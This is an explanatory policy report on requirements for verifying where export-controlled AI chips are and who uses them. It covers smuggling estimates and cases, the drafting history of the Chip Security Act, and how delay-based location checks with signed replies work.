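# Specified and performance-based requirements for verifying the location and use of export-controlled AI chips

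## What are the two kinds of requirement, and what problem do they address?

Export controls require companies to get government permission before sending certain goods abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them for "dual-use" goods, civilian products that also have military uses. BIS writes the rules, decides on license applications, checks on goods after export and penalizes violations.

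Advanced AI chips came under these controls in October 2022. Commerce tightened the limits a year later, and in April 2025 it added a license requirement for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to stay within the earlier limits. The government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives this chronology. Below, "covered chip" means any chip in the controlled categories, 3A090 and 4A090, or any product that contains one. Sending a covered chip to China or Hong Kong requires a license, whether it ships from the United States or from another country, such as Malaysia. But Chinese companies may generally rent covered chips in data centers outside China, subject to sanctions screening and some limits on end use.

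### Why control weakens after the first sale

A license names a destination and a user, but chips often change hands several times on the way. Nvidia sells some directly to the companies that will run them, some through server builders such as Super Micro and Dell, and some through distributors, who sell them on to small resellers around the world. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), Nvidia and the server builders are legally responsible for a later resale only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert the chips, that is, move them to a place or user that their authorization does not allow. Under BIS guidance, they have a duty to ask when they see a red flag, such as an order that does not fit the buyer's stated needs.

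Foreign resellers are liable too, because US export law still applies to a product after it leaves the country, and BIS can fine them on its own authority. Proving a violation is harder, because tracing a chip through a foreign company requires that company's records and perhaps a visit to its premises, which may be impractical unless the other government cooperates. The filings BIS already holds show how much has been shipped in total, but not what is in a given building today.

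BIS is also short of money, with a 2025 budget of $191 million for all its work, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS estimated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double what BIS spent on enforcement in a year. The administration has since asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, though Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would be enough.

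### How many chips, and by what routes

The most often quoted figure, about 140,000 chips smuggled to China in 2024, is the median of a simulation in that CNAS study, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The model covers two routes. In the first, shell companies buy small lots from resellers in third countries and re-export them. In the second, smugglers set up a real cloud company as a front, buy in bulk from server builders or chip makers, and send part of the purchase on to China. Nobody knows how many fronts exist or how much each one orders, so the model draws plausible values for these quantities thousands of times and records the spread of the totals. Many of the inputs came from press reports. The researchers also found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, which together implied a stock of around 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. They called these data patchy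 and likely unreliable.

Epoch AI's later estimate is a total of 660,000 "H100-equivalents" up to the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The unit measures computing power, so one newer chip counts as more than one H100. For 2024 alone, Epoch counts 169,000 physical chips, which is close to the CNAS figure, but the agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because Epoch took part of its method from the CNAS model. Epoch also uses a list of publicly alleged diversions, which it scales up to allow for undetected ones. This scaling is close to guesswork. Epoch assumes that about a quarter of diversion comes to light, a figure based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, but it allows for anything from 10 to 80 percent.

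Two cases make up about nine-tenths of the list. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a California server builder. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the alleged route:

1. The defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers and pose as their end user.
2. Super Micro shipped the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, to its own facilities in Taiwan and then on to the buyer.
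3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

Prosecutors say the buyer spent about $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth of servers reached China in a few weeks of spring 2025 while non-working replicas took their place at inspections. One of the three defendants, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October 2026. Super Micro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, and the company blames "three rogue individuals".

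The second case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that US authorities have been investigating since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). According to Bloomberg figures quoted by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. The uncounted chips are not necessarily in China, and the range Epoch gave this case in its model starts at zero. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the company then imported another $787 million of Nvidia chips, according to a Bloomberg finding relayed in Stanciuc's *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (2026).

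On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added a Chinese electronics executive, Shuwei Shao, to the Super Micro case. They allege that he financed server purchases for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated shipment to China. Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026) reports that the indictment also alleges that Megaspeed presents itself as a lawful cloud business but "facilitates the diversion" of Nvidia technology. Megaspeed is not a defendant, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026), and Nvidia's chief executive told Congress that he had seen no evidence of such a diversion.

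Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In a December 2025 statement, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected its sites over six months and that there was "no evidence" of illicit transfers (quoted in China Money Network, *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny*, 2026). In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its processors (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026).

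The December indictment also means that Epoch's estimates may count some servers twice. In April, Epoch treated the Southeast Asian buyer and Megaspeed as two companies with separate suppliers and added their chips together, but Megaspeed is now part of the Super Micro case.

The amount defendants have admitted to smuggling is much smaller. Hao Global, a Houston-area company, and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). Epoch puts that case at 1,776 H100s. Smuggling undoubtedly occurs, and its routes are fairly well understood, but its size is uncertain by a factor of five or more.

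### Location, user and use

Avellar and Grunewald sort methods for verifying exported chips by whether they check a chip's location, user, or use. A location check establishes whether the chip is still in the building, or at least the country, that the license names. A user check establishes who owns the chip or has access to it, and whether that party is what it claims to be. A use check establishes whether anyone is running prohibited work on the chip.

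A chip can pass one of these and fail another. The unexplained gap in Megaspeed's inventory is a question of location, while Megaspeed's suitability as a customer is a question about the user. AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reported that Nvidia's top lawyer told two House committees that Megaspeed's lack of revenue and ownership structure had raised no concerns in Nvidia's ordinary review. For use, *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives the example of a chip that might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor without leaving Singapore. A perfect location check would therefore stop smuggling but not the rental of chips to Chinese customers.

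### The same aim written as three rules

A specified requirement, also known as a design standard in the literature on regulation, names the technology or design that a company must use. A performance-based requirement sets a result that the company must achieve and leaves the method to the company. A menu rule falls between the two. It lists several accepted methods and lets the company choose any of them.

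The three example drafts below aim to keep every licensed chip out of prohibited countries. Their numbers are invented for illustration. The first is a specified requirement that relies on a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known location that sends the chip a message and times the reply. A long delay can mean that the chip is far away.

> No one may export a covered chip unless its firmware answers a timed message from a landmark server. The exporter shall have each chip checked in this way every 24 hours.

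This draft specifies the device and the schedule. An official can confirm half of it by examining the firmware before the chip leaves the factory. But it doesn't require anyone to find anything. If a thousand chips go silent one night, the exporter has still complied as long as the messages went out. The draft would need another clause to define what silence means and who must act on it.

A performance-based version turns this around:

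> The exporter shall use a method that detects at least 95 percent of diversions to a prohibited country within 30 days and raises a false alarm in no more than one in 1,000 checks on chips that have not moved.

This version of the rule specifies the result but not the method. Timed messages would satisfy it if they are good enough, and inspectors or a combination of the two might as well. The first number is a detection probability, the chance that a method detects a diversion within a stated time. The second is a false alarm rate, without which a company could comply by reporting every chip as missing. The draft doesn't specify how to show that a method reaches 95 percent, or who does the testing. It also doesn't specify whether a "diversion" is one chip or a shipment of five hundred. This matters because an inspector who samples a few dozen chips will probably notice that half a shipment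 is gone but will probably miss the loss of a single chip. A looser requirement, such as "exporters shall take effective measures against diversion", would also be performance-based, but nobody could test compliance with it.

The menu rule might read:

> Every 90 days, the exporter must verify the location of each covered chip by a timed reply to a landmark server, an on-site inspection by an accredited auditor, or a live video inspection.

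Companies get some choice of method, and officials have only a short list of things to check. But the methods on the list are unlikely to be equally good. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspection and timed replies as highly effective, and video inspection as medium because a company can stage or fake what the camera shows. Exporters watching their costs will tend to choose the cheapest method, and smugglers will tend to seek out customers of exporters who chose the weakest. If someone invents a better method later, it will stay off the list until BIS amends the rule.

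None of the three forms specifies who must do the checking after the original buyer resells the chip. The drafter has to add that, for instance by requiring exporters to write the duty into every sales contract. Bills also mix the forms. For example, the Chip Security Act, which was close to passing Congress in December 2026, requires location verification without naming a technique.

### What regulatory theory suggests

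US policy has favored performance-based requirements for decades. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, directs agencies, where feasible, to "specify performance objectives, rather than specifying the behavior or manner of compliance". The order's definition of a regulation includes rules on exports of non-defense goods, so it covers export rules for AI chips. The order applies only to agencies, so Congress can still write either kind of requirement into a statute.

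The reasoning behind that preference is mostly economic. Companies know their own operations better than a regulator does, so if they can choose the method, they will look for the cheapest one that works, and they gain by inventing a better one. A design standard removes that incentive and may lock in the technology available when officials wrote it. Cary Coglianese, Jennifer Nash and Todd Olmstead accept these advantages in *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003), but argue that performance-based regulation works only to the extent that the agency can specify, measure and monitor performance. Where it cannot, a design standard is better, because the company knows what it must do and an inspector can see whether it has done it. Coglianese later added, in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (2017), that firms may satisfy the measurement while defeating its purpose, much as a teacher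 may teach to the test.

Coglianese and David Lazer, in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), turn this into two practical questions: how easily can the regulator measure the result, and how much do the regulated companies differ from one another? A single technology suits an industry of similar firms. A performance rule suits one where results are cheap to measure. (Where neither holds, they favor a third approach, in which each company must write and follow its own plan for controlling the risk.)

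Neither kind of requirement clearly suits AI chips. A handful of designers make them and they closely resemble one another, which favors naming a technology. But they end up in places ranging from the campuses of the largest cloud companies to a reseller's storeroom, and one method is unlikely to suit them all. Measuring performance is the harder problem. Successful smuggling goes undetected, and when the best available estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million chips, BIS cannot hold an exporter to a count of chips lost. A workable performance rule would have to measure something else, most plausibly how often a method detects test chips that someone has deliberately moved. The government's general preference for performance objectives is a reason to try writing such a rule, but it provides little evidence that the rule will work.

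Theory can settle little more of the comparison, so the rest depends on how the two kinds of rule perform on security, evasion, cost and speed. Security is how much ordinary diversion a rule detects, weighed against any new weakness that the checking mechanism creates in the chip or the data center around it. Evasion concerns smugglers who know the rule and plan around it, as the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly did when they prepared for inspections. Cost includes what chip makers, their customers and BIS each pay, and a rule can look cheap when it only shifts the expense from one of them to another. Speed is how long it takes for checks to cover the chips in use, including those that exporters shipped before the rule took effect.

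## What does the Chip Security Act require?

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Secretary require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go abroad. The term includes any software, firmware, hardware or physical method of checking on an exported chip, so both an auditor's visit and a signal from the chip can qualify. The act has changed considerably since it was introduced and is now part of the annual defense bill, whose text came out on December 8, 2026.

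Unless otherwise dated, the provisions below come from the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), an amendment to the defense bill. Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who sponsored the act in the House, drafted the amendment in June 2026. The December bill may have changed some of these provisions.

### From location verification to a required result

The act began as two companion bills. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, leads the Senate bill, which dates from May 8, 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Representative Huizenga introduced the House version a week later with seven cosponsors, who are listed in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025). He and the cosponsors were evenly split between the two parties.

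AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI legislation, reproduces this first House text. The text gave the Secretary 180 days to require that covered chips be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export. This was close to a specified requirement, as described in the previous section. It named a function the product must have but left the technique open. It set no standard of accuracy, so a mechanism that could only identify which continent a chip was on would arguably have complied.

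By July 15, 2025, a revised draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), had replaced "outfitted with" with "secured by". The new wording can cover measures that aren't part of the chip, such as the on-site audits and company certifications that the draft included in a new list of acceptable mechanisms. The draft also doubled the time allowed, to one year. A discussion draft of August 29, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), weakened the wording again by calling for a mechanism that "permits location verification", which a mechanism could satisfy even if nobody verified the chip's location.

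The larger change came in March 2026, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee took up the bill. The main requirement in the committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), no longer mentions location verification. A chip instead needs a mechanism that "enables reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" to a destination of concern. Location is now one kind of evidence among several, so a cloud company that counts its servers, matches their serial numbers and documents every disposal might comply without measuring a chip's position. A location signal too imprecise to show that a chip is outside China would have met the 2025 wording but would not meet the new wording.

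The new result is also narrower than diversion in the ordinary sense. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that the Secretary adds. The 2025 versions required license holders to report credible information that a chip was at a location, or with a user, not specified in the license application. If a reseller moves servers from the licensed building in Malaysia to an unlicensed warehouse in Thailand, that is a diversion and may well be the first step in moving them to China. But a mechanism could fail to detect it and still meet the March and June requirements. The same is true if a chip stays in Malaysia but passes to a user whom the license does not allow.

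The committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on March 26, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after prosecutors announced the Super Micro case, which had given the effort "new urgency", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

| Version | What a covered chip needs | Time allowed | Reporting to BIS |
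|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 bill | Mechanisms that "implement location verification" | 180 days | Required, on credible information |
| July 2025 draft | The same, but the chip is "secured by" them | One year | Required, on credible information |
| August 2025 draft | A mechanism that "permits location verification" | One year | Required, on credible information |
| March 2026 committee text | A mechanism that enables "reliable verification" of whether diversion occurred, "to the maximum extent practicable" | One year | Required when a mechanism fails to confirm that no diversion occurred |
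| June 2026 amendment | The same result, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it | One year | Optional |

### How the June amendment loosened the committee's text

The March wording required the Secretary to secure reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". This phrase is demanding, at least on paper, because critics could point to a practicable method that Commerce had failed to require. The June amendment instead requires verification "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that the Secretary must first send to Congress.

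The Secretary therefore writes the report that limits their own obligation. The mechanisms it recommends must detect diversion effectively, but they must also be technically feasible and cost-effective and preserve American technological leadership. A Secretary who thought timed messages too costly, for example, could recommend annual audits alone, and the legal duty would then extend no further than those audits. Outsiders would find this hard to challenge in court because the amendment incorporates the procedural sections of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, one of which exempts export control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. In practice, the check would be Congress, which would receive the report about two months before the proposed rule is due.

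Both versions of the bill require the mechanisms to use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This protects chip makers from having to use technology that does not yet exist. It also means Commerce may have to leave a better method demonstrated after enactment out of the first rule and wait for the later round of enhancements.

The change to reporting may matter more in daily operation. The 2025 text required a license holder to report when it obtained credible information that something was wrong. A company without such information, perhaps because it had not looked, had nothing to report. The March text instead required Commerce's final rule to include a duty to inform BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, after a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This duty would cover chips that stopped responding.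 Evidence of tampering also had to be reported. FDD Action's *Action Alert* (2026), from an advocacy group that supported the bill, likewise listed mandatory reporting among the bill's provisions.

The June amendment changed "that includes a reporting requirement" to "that may include a reporting requirement". Commerce could still adopt the March system in full, or it could require companies to run the checks without making them report failures. The amendment still requires the Secretary to seek public comment on how companies should submit "such notifications", although nothing earlier in that subsection requires any.

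### What counts as a mechanism

The definition of a chip security mechanism names three methods and an open-ended category:

- **On-site audits or inventories.** Someone periodically inspects or counts the chips at the destination that the government approved for that user.
- **Company attestations.** A company periodically confirms that all its chips are accounted for.
- **Ping-based location verification.** The chip answers a landmark server's timed messages through secure software or firmware.
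- **Anything else that works.** The Secretary may accept other mechanisms, or combinations of mechanisms, that can show "with significant confidence" that no illegal diversion to a destination of concern occurred.

The definition does not say how often "periodic" audits must happen or how much notice the customer can get. Visits every five years would qualify, as would visits announced a month ahead. Rehman, who writes as a layperson, argues that inspections need to be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the customer can arrange the room before the auditor arrives. The replica servers described in the Super Micro indictment support her point. Commerce could require surprise visits under the definition but does not have to.

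Attestations come with the most conditions. In the July 2025 draft, only a company headquartered in the United States, or its subsidiary, could make one, and the Secretary had to find that it verifiably certified its "continuous and sufficiently secure control and operation" of the chips. This suits the large American cloud companies, which run their own data centers abroad and already keep inventories. The June amendment extends the required control to repair and disposal, which closes a gap because a chip that a technician removes as faulty, or that a company retires after four years, has a legitimate reason to leave the data center.

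The amendment also lets the Secretary accept attestations from any other entity the Secretary considers reliable. The continuous-control requirement mentions only the American company and its subsidiaries, so a foreign cloud company that Commerce had approved could argue that the requirement does not apply to it. Commerce could write an equivalent condition into its rule, but read literally, the amendment applies the stricter test to American companies, which are probably less likely to divert chips.

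The open-ended category, which covers mechanisms the bill does not name, changed along with the main requirement. The 2025 version required these mechanisms to achieve "geolocation verification with significant confidence". The June version requires them to show that no illegal diversion to a destination of concern occurred. It also lets the Secretary approve combinations, such as timed replies backed by occasional audits. The phrase "significant confidence" applies only to mechanisms in this category. Audits, attestations and timed replies are named in the bill and have to meet only the general test of enabling "reliable verification".

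### Who chooses, and what kind of rule is it?

The amendment appears to let the Secretary, rather than the exporter, choose the mechanism. Its main requirement instructs the Secretary to impose a mechanism on the product, and the report to Congress must identify the mechanisms that "the Secretary plans to propose". Rehman reads the March text in the same way. A list of alternatives can give the impression that an exporter may pick one, as in press accounts such as Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which describes a requirement to track chips through inspections, attestations or location signals.

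The act is hard to classify because it sets a result, as a performance-based requirement does, but leaves the method to the Department of Commerce. Companies will learn what kind of rule they face only when Commerce publishes it. If Commerce requires every covered chip to answer timed messages, the rule will be a specified requirement. If it lets any company choose among an audit, an attestation and a timed reply, the rule will be a menu rule. Commerce could also use the open-ended category to write a performance-based rule that accepts any mechanism able to detect a stated share of diversions within a stated time.

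Commerce may combine these, because the amendment lets it require mechanisms that "vary by geographical region and by party", depending on the risk of diversion and on wider security and foreign policy interests. An American cloud company in Ireland might only have to attest to its inventory, while a reseller in Southeast Asia might have to enable timed replies and admit auditors. This flexibility suits the variety of companies that hold the chips, but Commerce must decide which of them should face lighter requirements. That can be hard to judge, since even Megaspeed raised no concerns in Nvidia's ordinary review.

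The act is too vague to serve as a testable performance standard for Commerce. It does not define "reliable" or "significant confidence", and it sets no detection probability, false alarm rate or limit on how long a chip may be missing before someone notices. Congress might reasonably leave these numbers to specialists, but the amendment does not instruct Commerce to set them. A final rule could do no more than repeat the phrase "reliable verification" and list the three named methods.

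The act is also vague about who has to do the checking. The main requirement applies to the product rather than to a person, and Commerce has to ask for public comment on which "categories of persons" the requirement should cover. The act clearly excludes only companies that fabricate chips to someone else's design, such as Taiwan's TSMC, so the designer, the server builder, the distributor and the final customer could all be responsible.

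### Limits on the requirement

The amendment covers chips and computers in categories 3A090 and 4A090, along with related products, but only if their makers designed or marketed them for data centers. Central processors and most network switches are exempt. Gaming cards marketed for desktop computers are also exempt, even if a buyer later installs them in server racks.

The act applies when a chip is exported, sent from one foreign country to another, or transferred within a foreign country, so it would not automatically cover chips already overseas. A server that arrived in Singapore in 2025 would need the required mechanism only if its owner sent it to another foreign country or transferred it within Singapore, and a smuggler is unlikely to report doing so. The act also does not apply to chips inside the United States, so it does not cover the first stage of schemes to buy chips there and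 ship them abroad illegally.

Several limits respond to worries about what the mechanism might do to the product. They take the form of a rule of construction, a clause that tells readers how not to interpret the law. Nothing in the act "may be construed to direct the Secretary" to require:

- a mechanism that may hinder the chip's capability or functionality, such as a kill switch, which disables a chip remotely, or geofencing, which stops it from working outside a set area;
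- a mechanism that meaningfully undermines the chip's cybersecurity; or
- a location verification mechanism that needs physical changes to hardware.

The act could therefore lead to the detection of a smuggled chip but would not itself require anyone to switch it off. Stopping the chip's use would still depend on investigators or on some other legal authority. (The May 2025 bill had ordered a study of ways to modify chips that someone had acquired illicitly, as well as ways to verify what a chip is running. The July draft dropped both.)

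This clause establishes only that the act does not *direct* Commerce to require a kill switch, not that it forbids one. FDD Action therefore overstates the clause when it describes it as ensuring that the mechanisms do not affect how chips function. A separate provision preserves the department's other enforcement authority under export control law. The act leaves open whether that authority would support a kill switch, though a Secretary who tried to require one would be acting against the evident wishes of Congress.

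The limit on hardware requirements has loosened slightly. The 2025 drafts ruled out mandating any "hardware-based" location mechanism. The June amendment rules out only those that need physical changes, so Commerce could still require a method that uses security features already in the chip. The cybersecurity wording also loosened, from "undermine" to "meaningfully undermine", which implies that a new mechanism may carry some risk.

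The proposed regulation must also explain how the requirement would work in countries whose laws require certain data to stay within their borders or restrict what companies may share, and it must provide flexibility where those laws call for it. A record of where every server is could fall under such laws.

Finally, the Secretary can waive any part of the act, but only after making three findings:

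1. The mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness.
2. They are inconsistent with US national security interests.
3. Existing export control powers have not dealt with the problem of foreign chips that are available in sufficient volume and free of these requirements.

The June waiver addresses the concern that foreign customers might prefer a rival chip that does not report on them. To use it, the Secretary of Commerce must consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy, and give Congress 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. The 2025 drafts required only seven days' notice, but Commerce first had to try extending American controls to the foreign chips through a foreign direct product rule. The June version requires more explanation but does not require Commerce to try any specific measure first.

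### Enforcement and records

A violation of the act would count as a violation of the 2018 export control law, so BIS could impose its existing penalties. The Secretary could also verify the ownership and location of an exported chip directly, and keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user.

Such a record would give BIS the current locations that its existing filings lack. The drafters had not yet settled what it should contain in August 2025, when the draft still included the bracketed question "What is the record that is required to be maintained?" The June version lets Commerce demand the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, distribution or export, whereas the 2025 versions covered only license holders. BIS could then question a warehouse operator or a server builder as well as the license holder. But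 the record remains optional, which Rehman considers a mistake, and keeping it would cost money that BIS may not have.

### Deadlines

| Time after enactment | What the Secretary does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Begins an assessment of possible mechanisms and their costs |
| 210 days | Reports to Congress, with recommendations and a plan for introducing them |
| 270 days | Publishes a proposed rule |
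| One year | Publishes the final rule and requires the mechanisms |
| Two years, then annually for three more years | Assesses and reports on enhancements |
| Within two years of completing an assessment | May require the enhancements |

If the president signed the bill on December 31, 2026, with these deadlines intact, the report would be due on July 29, 2027, the proposed rule on September 27 and the final rule on December 31. Commerce would have 95 days to collect comments on its proposal, consider them and finish the rule. Commerce could move faster than these deadlines require. It could also miss them, and the amendment provides no default mechanism that would then take effect.

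The Act's more thorough assessment comes second, which is a weakness. The first assessment must cover the cost of adopting the mechanisms and recommend effective ones, but the Act does not explicitly require it to estimate the cost of evading them. In the second, Commerce must examine how easily someone could tamper with each method, whether it would slow the chips down or create new vulnerabilities, and what it would cost a smuggler to defeat it on a large scale. That last estimate is close to what a performance standard for evasion would need, but it is not due until a year after the first rule, so Commerce could choose the original mechanisms without it.

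Enhancements could take much longer to arrive. If Commerce used all the time available after its first assessment, they would become mandatory about four years after enactment. Those from the last annual assessment would become mandatory about seven years after enactment. Like reporting, requiring enhancements has become optional. The May 2025 bill called for the first such assessment within a year and said the Secretary "shall" then require any additional mechanism that Commerce found appropriate, but the bill now says "may".

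Companies might also benefit from these requirements. Both reports to Congress must include any recommendations for relaxing controls on the countries that can receive chips with these mechanisms. An exporter that can reliably show where its chips are might then find it easier to sell them in countries where Commerce now hesitates to allow sales. But Commerce may not recommend any changes, and a recommendation alone would not relax the controls.

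### Progress through Congress

The act's supporters turned to the defense bill because Congress passes one nearly every year. In July 2026, Chow reported a move to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control measures to the bill (*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026). In November, Newsroom America reported that the three measures were still under consideration for the Senate's version.

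Political pressure then increased, which *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) attributes to scrutiny of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. US officials have accused her of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Huang told Congress that he had shared no sensitive information. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time (Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

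The December 8 text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed by AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the Chip Security Act would add requirements for businesses to track their chips, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a power over advanced chip exports, and the MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. The defense bill would also have Commerce require a license for remote access to AI chips, which would address the rental of chips to Chinese customers.

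Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes the bill as a negotiated text that was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9 and would then go to both chambers for a final vote. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new controls within days. The Chip Security Act is not binding until Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.

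### Location verification in other federal policy

The act's sponsors present it as a way to carry out the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says that the bill directly supports the plan's recommendations, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, says that it advances the plan "by implementing location verification". However, the plan recommended only that Commerce and White House offices work with industry to *explore* using new or existing location verification features to make sure that advanced chips are not in countries of concern. It did not commit anyone to requiring these features, and it set no deadline.

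Commerce can also tighten export controls without waiting for Congress. In November 2026 it released an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the Nvidia scandal. It is unclear whether that rule, or any condition BIS attached to export licenses in 2026, requires companies to verify where their chips are.

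## How does a signal delay show where a chip is?

Delay-based (or ping-based) location verification would be the leading candidate if the Commerce Department required one technology for every covered chip. It times a chip's reply to a message to work out how far away the chip could be. Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking location and consider only this one both highly effective and non-invasive, since nobody has to enter the data center. Their account builds on *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which Brass and Aarne wrote in 2024 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Grunewald works.

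### The exchange between server and chip

A fast reply is useful only if it came from the right chip. The chip proves its identity with a pair of keys, which are large, mathematically related numbers. The private key stays inside the chip and produces digital signatures. Anyone with the public key can check a signature but cannot forge one. According to Edgeless Systems, a security software company, every H100 receives its own private key during production, and Nvidia issues a certificate for the matching public key. Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips never expose the private key to software, firmware or the computer around them.

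This proof of identity is called cryptographic attestation. Nvidia developed it for customers who want to confirm that a rented chip is genuine before they send it confidential data. When an H100 starts up, it also computes and signs a digest of its firmware, which would help reveal whether someone had altered the chip's low-level software.

Location verification puts the same key to a new use:

1. A landmark server generates a new random number, sends it to the chip and records the time.
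2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends back the signature.
3. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the chip's certificate.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

The server has to send a new, unpredictable number each time. If it reused an old one, the owner could record the chip's reply, ship the chip to China and play back the recording from a computer near the landmark. If the owner could guess the next number, they could have the chip sign it before shipping the chip. The chip doesn't need an accurate clock, because the server does all the timing.

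Most AI chips cannot manage this exchange alone, according to an unsigned, undated design document, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, that draws on interviews with seven academics. An ordinary processor in the same machine has to pass the messages along. This does not undermine the check as long as the processor cannot sign the reply for the chip. A relay in Kuala Lumpur could forward the random number to a chip in Shanghai, but the measured delay would still include the trip to Shanghai and back.

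The scheme therefore depends on the private key staying in the chip. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that someone with physical access and laboratory tools might be able to extract it. They propose identifying each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of the chip race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip. In a test on 24 rented H200 chips, the program matched a single run to the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and it made no errors when it used the better of two runs. The result is promising, but the sample is very small, and Tee and Happel have not yet shown that the fingerprints survive shipping, temperature changes or years of use.

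### From time to distance

The signal has to travel to the chip and back, so the calculation halves the travel time:

> maximum distance = signal speed × (round-trip time − processing time) ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms) in a vacuum and about 200 km in ordinary optical fiber. Because the signal travels to the chip and back, each millisecond of round-trip time adds 150 km to the chip's maximum possible distance at the vacuum speed, or 100 km at the fiber speed.

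Processing time is how long the chip takes to produce its signature. A verifier who subtracts too much will underestimate the distance by 150 km for each extra millisecond, at the vacuum speed of light. The verifier can safely subtract only the time the fastest possible chip would need, or nothing, which loosens the distance limit but keeps it valid. Variation in processing time is a serious problem for fingerprints. Tee and Happel's program takes about 2.9 seconds to run, so a 1 percent variation would be 29 ms, enough to hide a move of 4,350 km, roughly the distance from Kuala Lumpur to Beijing.

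Suppose a landmark server and a licensed chip are both in Kuala Lumpur, and the chip replies in 8 ms. Ignoring processing time, the chip is at most 800 km away at the fiber speed and 1,200 km away at the vacuum speed. Both distances rule out China, whose nearest part is Hainan, about 1,870 km away (leaving aside the islets and reefs that China holds in the South China Sea). A round trip must be shorter than about 18.7 ms to rule out China at the fiber speed, or 12.5 ms at the vacuum speed.

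| Round trip to Kuala Lumpur | Maximum distance at fiber speed | Maximum distance at vacuum speed | Is China ruled out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km | Yes |
| 8 ms | 800 km | 1,200 km | Yes |
| 12 ms | 1,200 km | 1,800 km | Yes |
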